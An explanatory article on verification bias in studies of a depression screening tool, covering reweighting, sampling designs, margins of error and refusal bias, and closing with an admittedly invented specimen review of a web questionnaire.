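Nearly 2,000 SCIDs would be expensive. Interviewing only the patients whom the tool flags would cost less and still find most of the cases, but it would distort the estimates of the tool's accuracy, a problem called verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes such selective testing as common in screening research, where the definitive test is often too expensive or invasive to give to everyone.

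Suppose 2,000 patients use a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and 200 of them are depressed. The tool flags 440 patients, 170 of them depressed. It clears 1,560, including 30 who are depressed. The researchers could interview all 440 flagged patients and a random third of the others, 520 people, among whom they would find about 10 missed cases. Each of those 520 stands for three patients, so the researchers multiply the 10 missed cases by three and recover the full 30. The results depend heavily on whether they take this step:

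| Who gets an interview | Interviews | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 85% | 85% |
| All flagged and a third of the rest, reweighted | 960 | 85% | 85% |
| The same people, not reweighted | 960 | 94% | 65% |
| Flagged patients only, counting the rest as healthy | 440 | 100% | 85% |

In the last row the tool appears to miss nobody, because nobody has looked for the people it missed.

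Reweighting can change results a lot. *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia* reports that the estimated prevalence almost doubled in two Brazilian surveys once the researchers corrected for the screening test's errors. It adds that such surveys rarely assess a sample of the people who screen negative. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a study that did follow some children who screened negative. Its researchers enrolled 290 injured children and planned to follow all 85 whom the screen rated "at-risk" but only the first 92 rated "low-risk". They then used the proportions in the children they had followed to estimate outcomes in the other 113. A random sample of 92 would have been safer, because the children who enrolled later may have differed from the first 92.

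Doing fewer interviews, however, makes the sensitivity estimate less precise. Each missed case in the sample counts three times, so chance affects the estimate more, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to about 8. To get back to 5 points with the same design, the researchers would need about 5,200 patients and 2,500 interviews, which is more interviews than if they had interviewed everyone in the original study.

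The problem gets worse as the sample of cleared patients shrinks. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* used simulations to show that the usual corrections fail when researchers find few missed cases. In one of its examples, only 97 of 6,745 people with a negative test had the definitive test. If the researchers here interviewed 100 of the 1,560 cleared patients, they would have about a 14% chance of finding none of the 30 missed cases. If they found none, reweighting would still estimate zero missed cases, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%.

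A better plan is to sample most heavily just below the cut-off, where missed cases should be most common. Suppose 360 of the cleared patients have vote shares between 30% and 50%, and that they include 24 of the 30 missed cases. Interviewing all 440 flagged patients, all 360 patients just below the cut-off and a random quarter of the other 1,200 cleared patients takes 1,100 interviews and gives a margin of about 6 points. That would be a reasonable minimum for the example tool. If the missed cases were mostly people who deny every symptom, with very low vote shares, the estimate would still be unbiased but the margin would be wider.

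Interviewers shouldn't know how the researchers chose the patients, since knowing that every patient was flagged would be a strong hint about the diagnosis. A simple random sample avoids that hint and needs no reweighting. *Validity of the posttraumatic stress disorders (PTSD) checklist in pregnant women* used one to select 641 women in Peru for a diagnostic interview within 15 days. But with random sampling, most of the interviews go to people without the condition.

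Some patients will refuse the interview, and they may differ from those who accept. In the American *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, 4,732 people took a clinical interview after a screening questionnaire and 8,043 did not. The two groups differed on 10 of 19 screening measures. The resulting bias averaged only 1.7 percentage points, but it exceeded 6 points on two measures. Weights can correct for this too. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a cervical screening study, weighted the 670 women who accepted a biopsy to represent all 781 who had come for an examination. The correction works only if people who refuse resemble people with the same test results who accept. That assumption could easily be false for depression, since some patients will refuse because they are too depressed to face an hour of questions.

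### A specimen review

The text below shows how a review of the example tool might look if the developers had handed over everything on the list. The tool and the reanalysis figures are invented.

> The developers advertise this 20-item web questionnaire as 94% accurate at detecting depression, without saying whether it is for screening or diagnosis. This review considers the easier claim, that it can screen adults in general practice. In cross-validation, the tool correctly classified 1,880 of 2,000 people as either members of online depression support groups who reported a diagnosis or paid panellists who reported none. The reviewer reproduced that figure from the raw answers. Accuracy fell to 88% without the two items about medication and therapy. Adding up the other 18 answers gave 87%, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. Three clinicians agreed that those 18 items cover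 the main symptoms of depression. However, these results don't establish that the tool detects depression, because nobody interviewed the participants and the developers surveyed the paid panel two months after the support groups. Reanalysis can't separate the differences in recruitment and timing from illness. Nobody has tried the tool on patients, so its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of its positive results that would be right in a clinic are all unknown. There is also no evidence that it measures severity, tracks recovery or distinguishes depression from anxiety. Nobody should use the result to diagnose, refer or reassure an individual, and the public web page should stop showing one. False reassurance is the greater danger, because a depressed person who reads "not depressed" may decide not to see a doctor. Researchers may use the tool in studies where participants don't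 receive their results. A clinic that wants to screen now should use the PHQ-9, which researchers have compared with diagnostic interviews many times. The developers should withdraw the 94% figure or state that it measures agreement with people's own reports of a diagnosis, in two groups recruited separately. The reviewer would reconsider screening use if a fixed version without the two treatment items did at least as well as the PHQ-9 in consecutive clinic patients, judged against interviews by clinicians who had not seen either result. If simply adding up the answers did equally well, the clinic should use that total instead of the machine-learning model.
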